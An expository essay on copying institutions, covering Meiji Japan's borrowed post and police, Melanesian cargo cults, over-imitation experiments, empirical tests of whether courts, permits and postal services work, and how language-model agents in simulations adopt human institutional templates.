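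Japan's postal service began in April 1871 between Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka. Its designer, Maejima Hisoka, was then in Britain, where he studied the British post, and on his return he expanded the service along British lines. Japan introduced a uniform national rate, a state monopoly and post office savings accounts. The government could not afford to build thousands of offices, so Maejima persuaded prosperous local families to run them from their homes for a small allowance and official standing. Private courier firms resisted because they stood to lose their trade, so Maejima steered them into a new transport company that carried freight and worked for the post.

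Japan already had the conditions its postal service needed, including relay stations along its main roads, a busy commercial economy, and schools that had taught perhaps two in five boys to read. There is also good evidence that the service worked. The United States, Britain and France had run their own post offices in Japanese ports, and all three had closed them by 1880. Diplomacy played a part, but their merchants would have objected if the Japanese post had often lost letters.

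Kawaji Toshiyoshi, a former samurai, went to Europe in 1872 to study police systems. He preferred the one in Paris, where the police answered to the national government, and in 1874 he became head of a new Tokyo force with a similar structure. The government had recently dissolved the samurai's domains, so he could recruit from thousands of literate men who were used to discipline and needed work. When the government later wanted police throughout the countryside, it hired a Prussian officer, Wilhelm Höhn, to train them and posted constables to live in the villages. The force was effective, but part of what it did well was watch the government's critics, which many citizens did not want.

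Japan modeled its navy on Britain's. A British mission of more than thirty men taught at the naval academy in Tokyo from 1873, and Japan bought many of its warships from British yards. As Japanese officers learned the work, the government let its foreign instructors go. It also drew on expertise from outside Britain, and in 1886 it hired a French engineer, Émile Bertin, to design warships. The navy defeated China's fleet in 1894 and Russia's in 1905, although the Russians had sailed halfway round the world before the decisive battle.

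The sociologist Eleanor Westney, who studied the police and the post in detail, concluded that copying an organisation in a new country always involves invention. The people who copy it must adapt the foreign pattern to its surroundings and also change the surroundings to suit the pattern. The courier firms are an example of the second kind of change. Westney's account is close to Teubner's but leaves more room for deliberate planning.

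Japan's borrowing was less successful in family law. Kahn-Freund notes that the government adopted German rules on contracts and property but modified those on the family, and that before the First World War even the modified rules largely failed to change how families behaved.

### What made the difference

Japanese officials could reject a foreign model after trying it. The government hired a French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, to draft much of a civil code and enacted it in 1890. Critics objected that it ignored Japanese custom, so parliament postponed it, and a new code that drew more on German law replaced it in 1898. Igbo communities had no such power over the warrant chiefs, and the British changed the system only after a revolt. Most Japanese had little say either. The state held the power to reject foreign models and used it mainly for its own purposes. In 1873 peasants rioted against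 conscription and burned some of the new schools, but the government kept both.

The power to refuse a model also made it easier to adapt, because officials who could reject all of it could also reject parts. But independence alone was not enough. Colombia was independent when it copied Spain's code, but it had few trained lawyers and apparently did not examine what it was adopting. Foreign imposition does not always make laws fail, either. The Netherlands received French codes when Napoleon annexed it, kept them after he fell, and replaced them with its own version in 1838, after Dutch lawyers had worked with them for a generation.

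Demand for the new institutions also differed. Japanese merchants already paid couriers to carry their letters, so a cheaper and more regular post was immediately useful to them. Igbo villages already had ways to settle disputes and did not need a chief to do it. They also had capable people in the elders and women's meetings that had long governed them, but the British design gave the work to others. Kawaji and Maejima, by contrast, built their organisations around former samurai and local families who had the necessary skills or standing.

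Two cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Historians know these cases because their outcomes were striking. Japan and southeastern Nigeria also differed in wealth, size and much else. Colonial rule may also explain the whole contrast, since a colony's subjects could neither choose what to import nor dismiss the people who ran it.

Two later papers draw advice from such experience. In *Development as Institutional Change* (2004), the American sociologist Peter Evans criticised what he called institutional monocropping, which means giving every country the same blueprint, based on an idealised version of British and American institutions. He wanted citizens to work out their own institutions through public discussion, and pointed to Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents helped to decide the city's budget. Such discussion brings in local knowledge and demand, but powerful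 groups can dominate it, and it needs some organisation already in place. In *Second-Best Institutions* (2008), the economist Dani Rodrik argued that the best institution for a country depends on which of its other weaknesses it can't soon remove. Suppose that firms in a country with poor courts keep their promises because they want to go on trading with one another. A modest improvement in the courts weakens that incentive by making it easier to leave a partner and deal with strangers, but the courts may still be too weak to enforce contracts. Trade could then become less reliable.

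## Cargo cults and copying without knowing why something works

Critics often use the term "cargo cult" for copying the visible parts of something successful without knowing which parts matter. The name comes from religious movements in Melanesia, the islands that stretch from New Guinea to Fiji. In the popular story, islanders saw aircraft bring food and equipment to military bases during the Second World War. After the war the planes stopped coming, so the islanders built imitation airstrips to bring them back. Military Times' *Who is John Frum?* (2025) describes believers still waving landing signals and gazing at the sky, as they have supposedly done since 1945.

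The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) made the story famous in *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech at the California Institute of Technology. He described runways lined with fires and a man in a hut wearing wooden headphones. "The form is perfect," he said, but no planes land. He thought some research likewise had the outward features of science, but the researchers usually did not make a habit of looking for and reporting anything that might prove their results wrong.

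One of Feynman's examples concerns a researcher named Young, who in 1937 tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been before. They still found it after Young made the doors look identical, disguised the smells and covered the corridor. He eventually discovered that they recognised the sound of the floor, and he solved the problem by laying the corridor on sand. According to Feynman, later researchers went on running rats through mazes but took no such precautions, so they copied the apparatus without the work that made its results meaningful.

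Programmers use the phrase differently. In "cargo-cult programming", someone includes code that does nothing, often because it once seemed to fix a bug. Shirriff (2025) points out in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* that this is the opposite of Feynman's meaning, because the program works even though the programmer doesn't know why. Testing the results would therefore expose the bad science Feynman described, but it wouldn't reveal the useless code in a working program.

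### What happened in Melanesia

Much of the popular story is wrong. Colonial officials described such a movement in 1919, long before the war. Shirriff found that believers expected ships far more often than planes, and he found very few reports of wooden aeroplanes. He suspects that the popular image comes from *Mondo Cane*, a 1962 film with scenes, probably staged, of a bamboo plane on a mountaintop runway. A Los Angeles cinema showed it two months before Feynman's speech, though there is no proof that Feynman saw it.

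Parts of the story have a basis in fact. In 1943 a patrol in New Guinea found a bamboo "wireless house" with a rope aerial, which villagers had built to receive news of Jesus's return. The British anthropologist Peter Worsley recounted in Scientific American's *50 Years Ago* (1959) that American troops landing in the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, found people already preparing airfields, roads and docks. At least one homemade airstrip worked. The Miyanmin people of New Guinea cleared it with hand tools in 1966, a patrol found it usable, and Baptist missionaries began landing there every month with medicine and goods for a store.

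In a typical movement, a prophet announced that the world was about to change completely and that God or the ancestors would bring "cargo", the pidgin word for goods. Many believers thought their ancestors had made the goods for them and Europeans were stealing them on the way. Worsley considered this a logical conclusion from what people could see. Islanders had never seen a factory, but they saw Europeans write on scraps of paper and receive shiploads of goods, while islanders worked for weeks for very little. Some therefore copied European customs that might hold the secret of getting cargo, such as sitting at tables decorated with bottles of flowers.

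The anthropologist Peter Lawrence, who traced the movements around Madang in New Guinea from 1871 to 1950, put more weight on older beliefs. People there thought that producing anything took both human effort and help from spirits. If a garden needed ritual as well as digging, making a steel axe presumably needed ritual too. Lawrence also noted that people earned respect by exchanging wealth as equals, so they could expect cargo to bring a different relationship with Europeans as well as goods.

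### What the movements did for their members

In the late 1930s, people on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu began speaking of a mysterious figure called John Frum. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) reports that he told them to return to their original lands and to resume dancing and drinking kava, a mild drug that Presbyterian missionaries had tried to ban. He also foretold American help, and American forces did arrive in 1942. The movement therefore can't have begun as an attempt to bring back the wartime planes. It gave people a way to defy the missionaries and the colonial government, which deported the movement's leaders but failed to stop it. The movement's promises later shifted from goods to local autonomy and then to development projects.

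In 1946 Paliau Maloat founded a movement in the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, with a detailed programme of reform. *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith 2021) describes how his followers pooled money for new businesses, sought more equality between men and women, and tried to abandon costly marriage payments. At frequent compulsory meetings, villagers voted by show of hands on matters such as fishing trips and who should cut the grass. In 1947 prophecies spread among them that the dead would soon return with cargo, and some destroyed their property in expectation. The cargo never came, but the movement survived as a church and a political bloc, and voters elected Paliau to the territory's parliament in the 1960s.

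Worsley argued that such movements united villages that had been separate and often hostile. In a society without a state, a leader who speaks for one clan's spirits has little authority over other clans, but a prophet with a message from a higher power can appeal to them all. Worsley expected the movements to fade as islanders gained councils, trade unions and other political bodies that could unite them instead. Few new movements appeared after most of the colonies became independent in the 1970s. That fits his account, though Lindstrom notes another possible reason, that local authorities had grown strong enough to stop a troublesome prophet.

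An outsider who judges a cargo cult only by whether the goods arrive will miss any other function it has. Malaita, the island with the little-used courthouse at Auki, had a movement after the Second World War called Maasina Rule, which some observers labelled a cargo cult. Anthropologists have since argued that it was mainly nationalist. Its members wrote down customary law and held their own courts, and after years of arrests and civil disobedience the British allowed Malaita a council of its own.

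Observers can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking the belief in cargo. Theodore Schwartz and Lenora Shargo, who came to the Admiralty Islands in 1953 as assistants to the anthropologist Margaret Mead, lived among Paliau's followers and at first saw mainly the reforms. They did not discover until early 1954 that many of their neighbours were secretly consulting the dead about cargo almost every night. Schwartz and Smith therefore object to treating cargo as a mere symbol of political hopes. They think believers would have received the ancestors coldly if they had returned without goods.

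By that standard the movements failed, and some did great harm. In 1959 the New York Times reported that between 5,000 and 7,000 people had eaten their entire food reserves while waiting for spirit ships. Greater unity does not cancel such losses. Observers can also credit almost any gathering with "unity" afterwards, so a hidden function needs as much evidence as an obvious one. Paliau's message took hold in some villages and not in others, so researchers could have compared how well the two groups cooperated later, though the villages that joined might have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

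### The dispute over the label

The term "cargo cult" began as an insult. It first appeared in print in 1945, when Norris Bird, a long-time colonial resident, warned magazine readers that Christian teaching about equality was unsettling New Guineans. Anthropologists soon adopted the term, but most have since dropped it. They object that it lumps together movements with little in common, that "cult" belittles sincere belief, and that it makes political demands look irrational. The last objection still matters in West Papua, where some writers have applied the label to movements against Indonesian rule.

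Outside anthropology, critics apply the phrase "cargo cult" to almost anything they dislike. *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (Lindstrom 2013) collects examples including election campaigns, business plans and baseball pitching. A minority of anthropologists defend the phrase. Schwartz and Smith argue that many movements really were about cargo, and that the hope of a perfect world is so common across human societies that it should carry no stigma. Their argument is reasonable for particular movements in the Admiralty Islands. But people who use the phrase for failed copying in general blame the copier's ignorance before asking what the copier wanted.

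### Experiments with puzzle boxes

Copying everything is sensible when the cause of a result is hidden. Experiments show that people often do it even when they can see that some of what they copy has no effect.

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top and one in the front. A demonstrator first pushed a stick into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier, and then used it to pull a reward out through the front. With the clear box, an observer could see that the barrier made the first action useless. Twelve young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four watched three demonstrations before their first attempt and one more before each later attempt.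 Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and then they switched.

The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
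| Children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

The chimpanzees copied the useless action when they couldn't see inside the box and mostly dropped it when they could. Those that started with the clear box also ignored the top hole of the opaque one, apparently because they remembered what they had seen. In two further tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that would miss it or was blocked by a clear barrier, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless. The children copied the useless action with both boxes. Other studies had found that children of this age could tell useful actions from useless ones, so a lack of understanding is unlikely to explain the copying.

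Psychologists now call this over-imitation. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told the children to get the sticker however they liked and left the room. They still copied her. But a human demonstrated the task to both species, which may have given the children more reason to conform.

Later work suggests that over-imitation is more than childish obedience. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor opened the box with a mixture of necessary and unnecessary actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all the unnecessary actions, though nobody had asked them to copy and they did not know they were in an experiment. Researchers have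 found over-imitation in several cultures, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* puts its start at about 14 months of age. Even *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes other claims about what apes lack, accepts that nobody has yet shown apes copying actions they can see are useless.

Why people do this is less clear. They may wrongly think the extra action helps. In line with this, *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied a useless action less often if the demonstrator used a different tool for it. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* warns that an action may look irrelevant to the experimenter who designed the box but not to the observer.

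Or people may think the action is the proper way to do the task, like clinking glasses before a drink. Both explanations can be true. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports an experiment in which children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but favoured the kind one's method once they knew the task had more than one solution. If children copy partly to follow a custom or to be like someone, an experimenter who measures only how efficiently they reach the sticker is testing for the wrong function, like the outsider who counts planes.

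### When copying preserves what nobody understands

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way practices change as people learn them from one another, see great value in faithful copying. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a well-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a staple root in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook might well conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. But the remaining cyanide could poison her family over many years. The women avoid this by doing what their mothers did, whether or not they know the reason.

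Henrich contrasts this with Africa, where Portuguese traders introduced cassava without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and where chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some regions. The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive, because poisoning also depends on the variety of cassava, drought and the rest of people's diet. Many African communities have developed effective preparation methods of their own.

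In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which participants moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two new wheels would be faster. In other chains, people could also write down a theory for their successor. This did not improve understanding, and it often narrowed the search, because people who inherited a theory about one property of the wheel tended to neglect another that also mattered.

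A newcomer might have good reason to copy every step of a practice without knowing why it works. Suppose the practice has ten steps, of which three are essential, and the newcomer can't tell which. Leaving out one step at random saves an hour of work but has a 3 in 10 chance of ruining the result. If a ruined result is as bad as losing 100 hours of work, the newcomer risks an average loss of 30 hours to save one. Copying every step makes less sense if failure does little harm and shows at once, because the newcomer can then leave out each step in turn and see what happens.

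People who copy a practice without knowing why it works preserve its function only if they copy all of it. Someone who has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of ten essential steps right will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. Institutions are harder to copy than recipes because many of their essential steps are unwritten habits, which are hard for a person or a program to learn from text alone.

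Results must also influence which versions survive. In the wheel experiment, everyone saw the wheel's exact speed after each attempt and could keep the better arrangement. Amazonian families presumably had many generations to abandon methods that made people ill, though nobody recorded the process. In a capability trap, the versions that look right to funders survive instead. Even a practice with a long record of good results may be useless somewhere else. Days of washing and waiting protect people who eat bitter cassava, but they are mostly wasted on sweet varieties, which contain far less cyanide.

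## How researchers test whether a human institution works

Researchers cannot directly measure what a court or a budget law achieves. They have to infer it from what they can observe, such as whether people follow the written rules or how an office handles a task it is given.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, distinguished rules-in-form from rules-in-use. Rules-in-form are written in statutes and handbooks. Rules-in-use are those that people would cite to justify their actions to one another, and that somebody monitors and enforces. A farmer who takes water only on Tuesdays because his neighbours would otherwise fine him is following a rule-in-use, even if no document mentions Tuesdays. If he does so only because he prefers Tuesdays, it is a habit rather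 than a rule. An observer therefore has to watch what people do and find out what happens to those who do something else.

Mozambique's budget system shows how far the two kinds of rules can diverge. After its civil war, the country rewrote its public finance laws and introduced a modern electronic system for handling government money. Donors grade budget systems from A to D under a framework called Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability. Pritchett and colleagues report that only South Africa and Mauritius scored higher in Africa. But Mozambique averaged a B on the indicators of form and a C on the indicators of practice. Its budget documents were exemplary, but little was known about what happened to the money afterwards. Internal audit was weak, and the units that delivered services reported little or nothing. Officials in the spending ministries partly blamed the reforms, saying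 that the new systems required management skills they didn't have and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

A gap of one grade is modest, and its size depends on someone's judgment about which indicators measured form. The gap could also reflect a delay, since a parliament can pass a law in a day but officials need years to learn new procedures. Grading the system again later would help distinguish delay from mimicry, because a gap caused by delay should shrink. Even an A for practice would show only that officials followed the procedures, not that clinics received their medicines.

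In "Sham Constitutions", the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg similarly compared the rights listed in constitutions around the world with the rights that governments upheld. They looked separately at civil and political freedoms, social and economic rights, and personal rights such as freedom from torture. Law introduced the study in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, quoting the American judge Antonin Scalia's remark that "every banana republic has a bill of rights". Before the study, scholars knew that many governments ignored their constitutions, but not how many or how badly.

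Such a comparison detects broken promises, but it does not measure how well a country is governed. Suppose one constitution lists ten rights and the government upholds six of them, while another lists two and the government upholds only those two. The first country has a shortfall of four and the second has none, yet people in the first enjoy more rights. A government may also respect rights for reasons unrelated to its constitution. Australians have most of the usual rights, although their federal constitution contains few of them. Ratings of practice usually rest on reports by foreign governments and human rights groups, which may learn least about the most secretive states.

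### How long a building permit takes

For its Doing Business reports (discontinued in 2021), the World Bank asked local lawyers and accountants how long a standard firm would need to complete various procedures if everyone followed the regulations. In its separate Enterprise Surveys, it asked managers how long the procedures had taken. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the answers for operating licences, construction permits and imports, and found that the official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. The median official time for a construction permit was 177 days, while the median time firms reported was 30 days, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

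The differences among firms in the same country are even more informative than the averages. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, report that a construction permit in India in 2014 officially took about 180 days. Firms that obtained one reported an average of 33 days, but some had waited one day and others a year. If officials had applied a single rule, similar firms should have waited about as long as each other. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett concluded that many firms face "deals" instead of rules, with the outcome depending on whom a firm knows, whom it pays or which fixer it hires.

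The World Bank's *Deals vs Rules* argues that if every firm could buy the same deal, waiting times would cluster around two values, one for firms that paid and one for firms that refused. In most countries the times are widely scattered, which suggests that officials offer different firms different terms. Bribes are also more common where official and actual times are further apart. In a companion study of Africa, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett found that this gap grows as the formal requirements become more burdensome.

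An honest office would also produce some spread, because a chemical works needs more scrutiny than a garden wall. Comparing firms with similar projects would reduce this problem. The surveys also omit firms that gave up or built without a permit, and those firms may have fared worst. The spread also doesn't show that bribes get firms faster service. *Deals and Delays* tested that idea with the same surveys and found that firms facing demands for bribes generally waited longer than others. Officials may have delayed those firms to extract the money.

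Speed is also an ambiguous measure, because a permit may come quickly either because the office is efficient or because nobody looked at the plans. Kar and colleagues called a permit quick if it took no more than 15 days. By that definition, 94 per cent of the permits in their Sudanese survey were quick, compared with 83 per cent in Malaysia, which has a far more capable government. Across 136 surveys, the typical share of quick permits fell from over 60 per cent in the weakest states to under 20 per cent in the strongest. Kar and colleagues inferred that quick permits often result from officials skipping the checks.

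They also estimated what happens when a country adds 100 days to its official time. With rounded figures, one of their models gives:

change in the share of quick permits, in percentage points = 100 × (0.07 − 0.03 × state capability)

State capability in the data runs from near 0 to about 8. In a fairly capable state (a score of 5), the longer procedure reduces the share of quick permits by 8 points, as expected. In a very weak state (a score of 1), it raises the share by 4 points, apparently because firms and officials evade a rule that nobody could realistically follow. This would be a case of premature load bearing. But the figure of 0.07 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence that stricter rules backfire in the weakest states is tentative. The model better supports the milder conclusion that stricter rules have less of their intended effect where the state is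 weak.

### Letters to streets that do not exist

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. A functional probe avoids this by giving an institution a small real task and recording what it does. Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, tested the world's postal services this way. Between December 2010 and February 2011 they posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. The addresses had real cities and postcodes but fictitious businesses and streets. Each envelope had a return address in New Hampshire and a request to send it back if it was undeliverable.

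All 159 countries had accepted the same international rule that they must return such letters within a month. The sender's country bore the expense, so poor countries could not blame the cost of postage. Corruption was also unlikely to affect the result, because postal workers could not ask an absent American for a bribe, and each envelope held a single sheet of paper, so there was nothing to steal.

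About 59 per cent of the letters came back within roughly a year, and 35 per cent within three months. High-income countries returned 85 per cent and low-income countries 32 per cent. All ten letters came back from 21 countries, including Norway and Japan but also Algeria and Uruguay. None came back from 16 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Ghana.

Equipment accounted for part of the difference. Some postal services have databases that include street names, so a machine can spot a false address at once. These databases, the number of letter boxes per worker, the alphabet used and the distance from the United States together explained about 30 per cent of the variation in letters returned per postal worker. Countries that experts rated as hiring officials on merit did better than others with similar equipment. Relative pay in the public sector made no clear difference.

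Less corrupt and more accountable governments returned more letters, even among countries with similar incomes. Chong and colleagues used this finding to answer the objection that a poor country might sensibly ignore misaddressed foreign mail and spend its effort elsewhere. If that were so, they argued, well-run governments would return fewer letters. The letters are therefore a reasonable rough measure across many countries, but they are much less reliable for any single country, because ten letters is a small sample. If each letter's fate is independent, a postal service that normally returns 80 per cent of such letters has an 11 per cent chance of returning all ten, and one that normally returns 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of returning none.

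A probe also shows only how an institution handles one kind of task. A postal service might throw away puzzling foreign letters and still deliver domestic mail every morning. Someone who filed a small claim at the Auki courthouse would learn whether a magistrate came to hear it, but not whether magistrates judge fairly. The task has to look ordinary too, because if postal managers had known about the letters, they could have told their staff to watch for streets named after economists.

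### Delhi drivers who could not drive

A driving licence implies that its holder can drive, so researchers can test a licensing office by testing the people it has approved. In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) followed 822 men in Delhi who wanted a licence and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay, for getting a permanent licence within 31 days of the learner's licence, one day more than the legal minimum wait. Another group received free driving lessons, and the comparison group received neither.

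Those who obtained a licence then faced a surprise driving test. The examiner first asked each man to do things like find the clutch and tell the accelerator from the brake. The examiner immediately failed anyone who made a mistake and refused to take him on the road. Among licence holders, 61 per cent failed at this stage in the comparison group, 69 per cent in the bonus group and 11 per cent in the group offered lessons. The difference between the comparison and bonus groups could be due to chance.

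Interviews showed that 70 per cent of licence holders in the comparison group had never taken the official road test. Most applicants hired an "agent" who dealt with the office for them, and only 12 per cent of those who did took the test. Licence holders in this group spent an average of 1,127 rupees, although the official fees came to 450. Of those who began by taking the test without an agent, about 35 per cent failed, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. The official test therefore did little to identify unsafe drivers, but it gave applicants a reason to pay an agent.

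Bertrand and colleagues also sent actors to the agents with different requests. Agents were willing to get a licence at the usual price for every actor who said he had no time to learn to drive. But almost none could shorten the 30-day wait, and they were much more likely to turn away actors without proof of age or address. Bertrand and colleagues suggested that officials could bend only the rules that their supervisors couldn't check. Supervisors can check a date or a proof of age later, but nobody can tell from a file whether the applicant could drive, so an auditor who read the files might have concluded that the office was working well.

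The study included only men, because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out, and about half the participants obtained a licence and returned for the final session. The working paper found that men offered lessons were not significantly more likely to obtain a licence than the comparison group. The published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that they were more likely to, so skill may have had some effect. The surprise test also can't measure the overall effect of licensing. Some people may learn to drive because they expect an examination, and others may be put off driving by the expense. Measuring the overall effect would require a similar city without licences.

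### Rules that people ignore and rules that do not help

The Delhi office enforced the 30-day wait but not the road test. The wait presumably exists to give learners time to practise. Yet 77 per cent of the licence holders in the bonus group said that nobody had taught them to drive, even though they had waited the required time.

The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell revised the original idea of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) by distinguishing two forms of it. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but the rule does little for its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common because funders, governments and auditors increasingly check whether organisations follow their own rules, which makes rules harder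 to ignore without making it easier to show that they help.

Researchers can detect policy–practice decoupling by comparing the rule with what people do, preferably during unannounced visits. That comparison can't detect means–ends decoupling, because everyone may be following the rule. Researchers must instead compare results in places with and without the rule. The study of teacher absence in India's school programme lacked this comparison because it had no group of similar schools outside the programme.

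Suppose a ministry requires teachers to file a weekly lesson plan, and inspectors find that 95 per cent comply. The ministry then excuses a random half of its schools from the rule for two years, and pupils in both halves learn to read equally well. The plans evidently do little for reading, though they may help substitute teachers, who weren't asked. Stricter inspection would make matters worse by taking more of the teachers' time.

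The ministry had to check whether teachers wrote the lesson plans before it compared reading scores. Without that check, equal scores could have meant either that lesson plans don't help or that they would help but hardly any teacher wrote one.

### Who enforces the rule

A rule is more likely to work if somebody has a reason to defend it and the means to do it. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested this idea with six political rights in 186 countries. They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming unions and political parties, from those they exercise individually, such as free speech. A union has members, money and perhaps lawyers, and it may cease to exist if the government takes away its rights. Someone the police punish for a speech may have to fight the case alone. Chilton and Versteeg found that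 putting organisational rights in a constitution was associated with better protection in practice, but found no such association for individual rights.

The direction of cause is uncertain, because a country with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into its constitution, and those unions might have protected themselves without the constitutional rights. Organisations can also exist mainly on paper. For example, a union whose leaders are appointed by the government is unlikely to take the government to court.

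Adding more rights may even do harm. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that a government can use a long list of rights as an excuse to neglect the ones it dislikes. A survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile suggested that the public sees no downside to extra rights. But in data from 1946 to 2018, countries whose new constitutions listed many rights protected rights less well in practice than those whose new constitutions listed fewer. Governments that never intended to respect rights may list the most, which would produce the same pattern even if long lists did no harm.

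Who enforces a rule helps to explain the Delhi results. The applicant wanted a licence, the agent wanted a fee, and the official had something to gain from both. Other road users bore the risk, but they weren't present and couldn't know that an applicant had skipped the test. By contrast, Ostrom studied pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations, where the people who watched for cheating were usually users themselves or answerable to the users.

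Changing who pays the enforcer can change how well a rule is enforced. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Kar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and others, which found that the reported emissions bore little relation to the real ones and clustered just below the legal limit. Duflo's team assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution. The other factories kept the old arrangement, so the researchers could attribute these improvements to the new one.

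Researchers can combine these tests, since each has different blind spots.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the written rules with what people do | Rules that people ignore | Useless rules that people follow |
| Measure the spread among similar cases | Officials who treat similar people differently | Bad rules that officials apply evenly |
| Functional probe | Failure at one particular task | Other tasks, and what would happen without the institution |
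| Compare results with and without the rule | Rules that do not serve their purpose | The reason for a lack of effect, and effects that nobody measured |
| Find out who enforces the rule | Rules that nobody has the motive and means to defend | Enforcers who exist only on paper |

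## How language-model agents come to copy human institutions, and where the analogy fails

In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) imagined the discovery of an inhabited island unknown to the rest of the world. They argued that outsiders could predict much of what would happen next without knowing anything about the islanders. The island would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations and a census with standard categories. Economists would recommend policies from a few tables of data, without visiting. The islanders would adopt an advanced constitution and a development plan but struggle to carry them out, because creating a ministry of education is easier than building schools. As the plans failed, people would become cynical, and officials would respond mainly by making more plans.

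More than 130 new states had formed since 1945, and Meyer and colleagues found that states were far more alike than their wealth and traditions would suggest. They described the people who build states as "enactors of scripts" more than as independent decision-makers. In the 1950s, for example, UNESCO statisticians needed comparable figures on schooling, so they chose to report enrolment for six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

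A new society of agents resembles the island because it can copy standard human institutions before it has any of its own. This may explain why agents can produce constitutions and courts within days. The comparison is weaker for what happens afterwards, because agents may have no equivalent of the chiefs, gods and ways of feeding themselves that the islanders already had, and may not suffer as the islanders would if the new institutions failed.

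### Three routes for a human template

A human template is a pattern from human society for an institution or role. Agents can get one from the text their model was trained on, from the prompt or simulated world a researcher gives them, or from a designer who builds it into the system.

The prisoner's dilemma provides some evidence that training text influences how models act. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that larger models failed to defect when the game used its usual names. A pattern of activity inside the models overrode an earlier leaning towards defection. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" triggered this pattern, but neutral labels did not. The pattern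 was already present in a base model, which had been trained on text but not yet to follow instructions, though that comparison covered only one pair of models and one game. If names can outweigh payoffs there, a building labelled "court" might lead agents to act as judges and litigants even if the court can't decide anything. This is an inference, since the experiment contained no institutions.

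A simulated world can supply the template more directly. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a town with a town hall, a police station and a constitution of five articles, which the agents could amend if 70 per cent of them agreed. In a town where Anthropic's model Claude ran every agent, the agents passed a tax on inactivity on the first day. The idea was already in one of the role descriptions, which listed taxes, bounties, penalties and redistribution, and called for an economy "where doing nothing is expensive". The agents also required public research claims to be testable, but the original constitution already required checkable evidence before any discovery could be recognised. Towns that ran on other models received the same text and turned out very differently, so the text influenced the laws but did not determine them.

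Researchers may also supply a template without meaning to. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary project in which a researcher turns a simple model of how new products spread into a simulation with talking agents. The agents might chat about the weather or never stop talking, so the researcher tells them to discuss the product and limits how long they talk. They forget what they said in earlier years, so the researcher adds a memory and tells them to use it. Eventually the researcher is directing much of a decision that the agents were supposed to reach by themselves.

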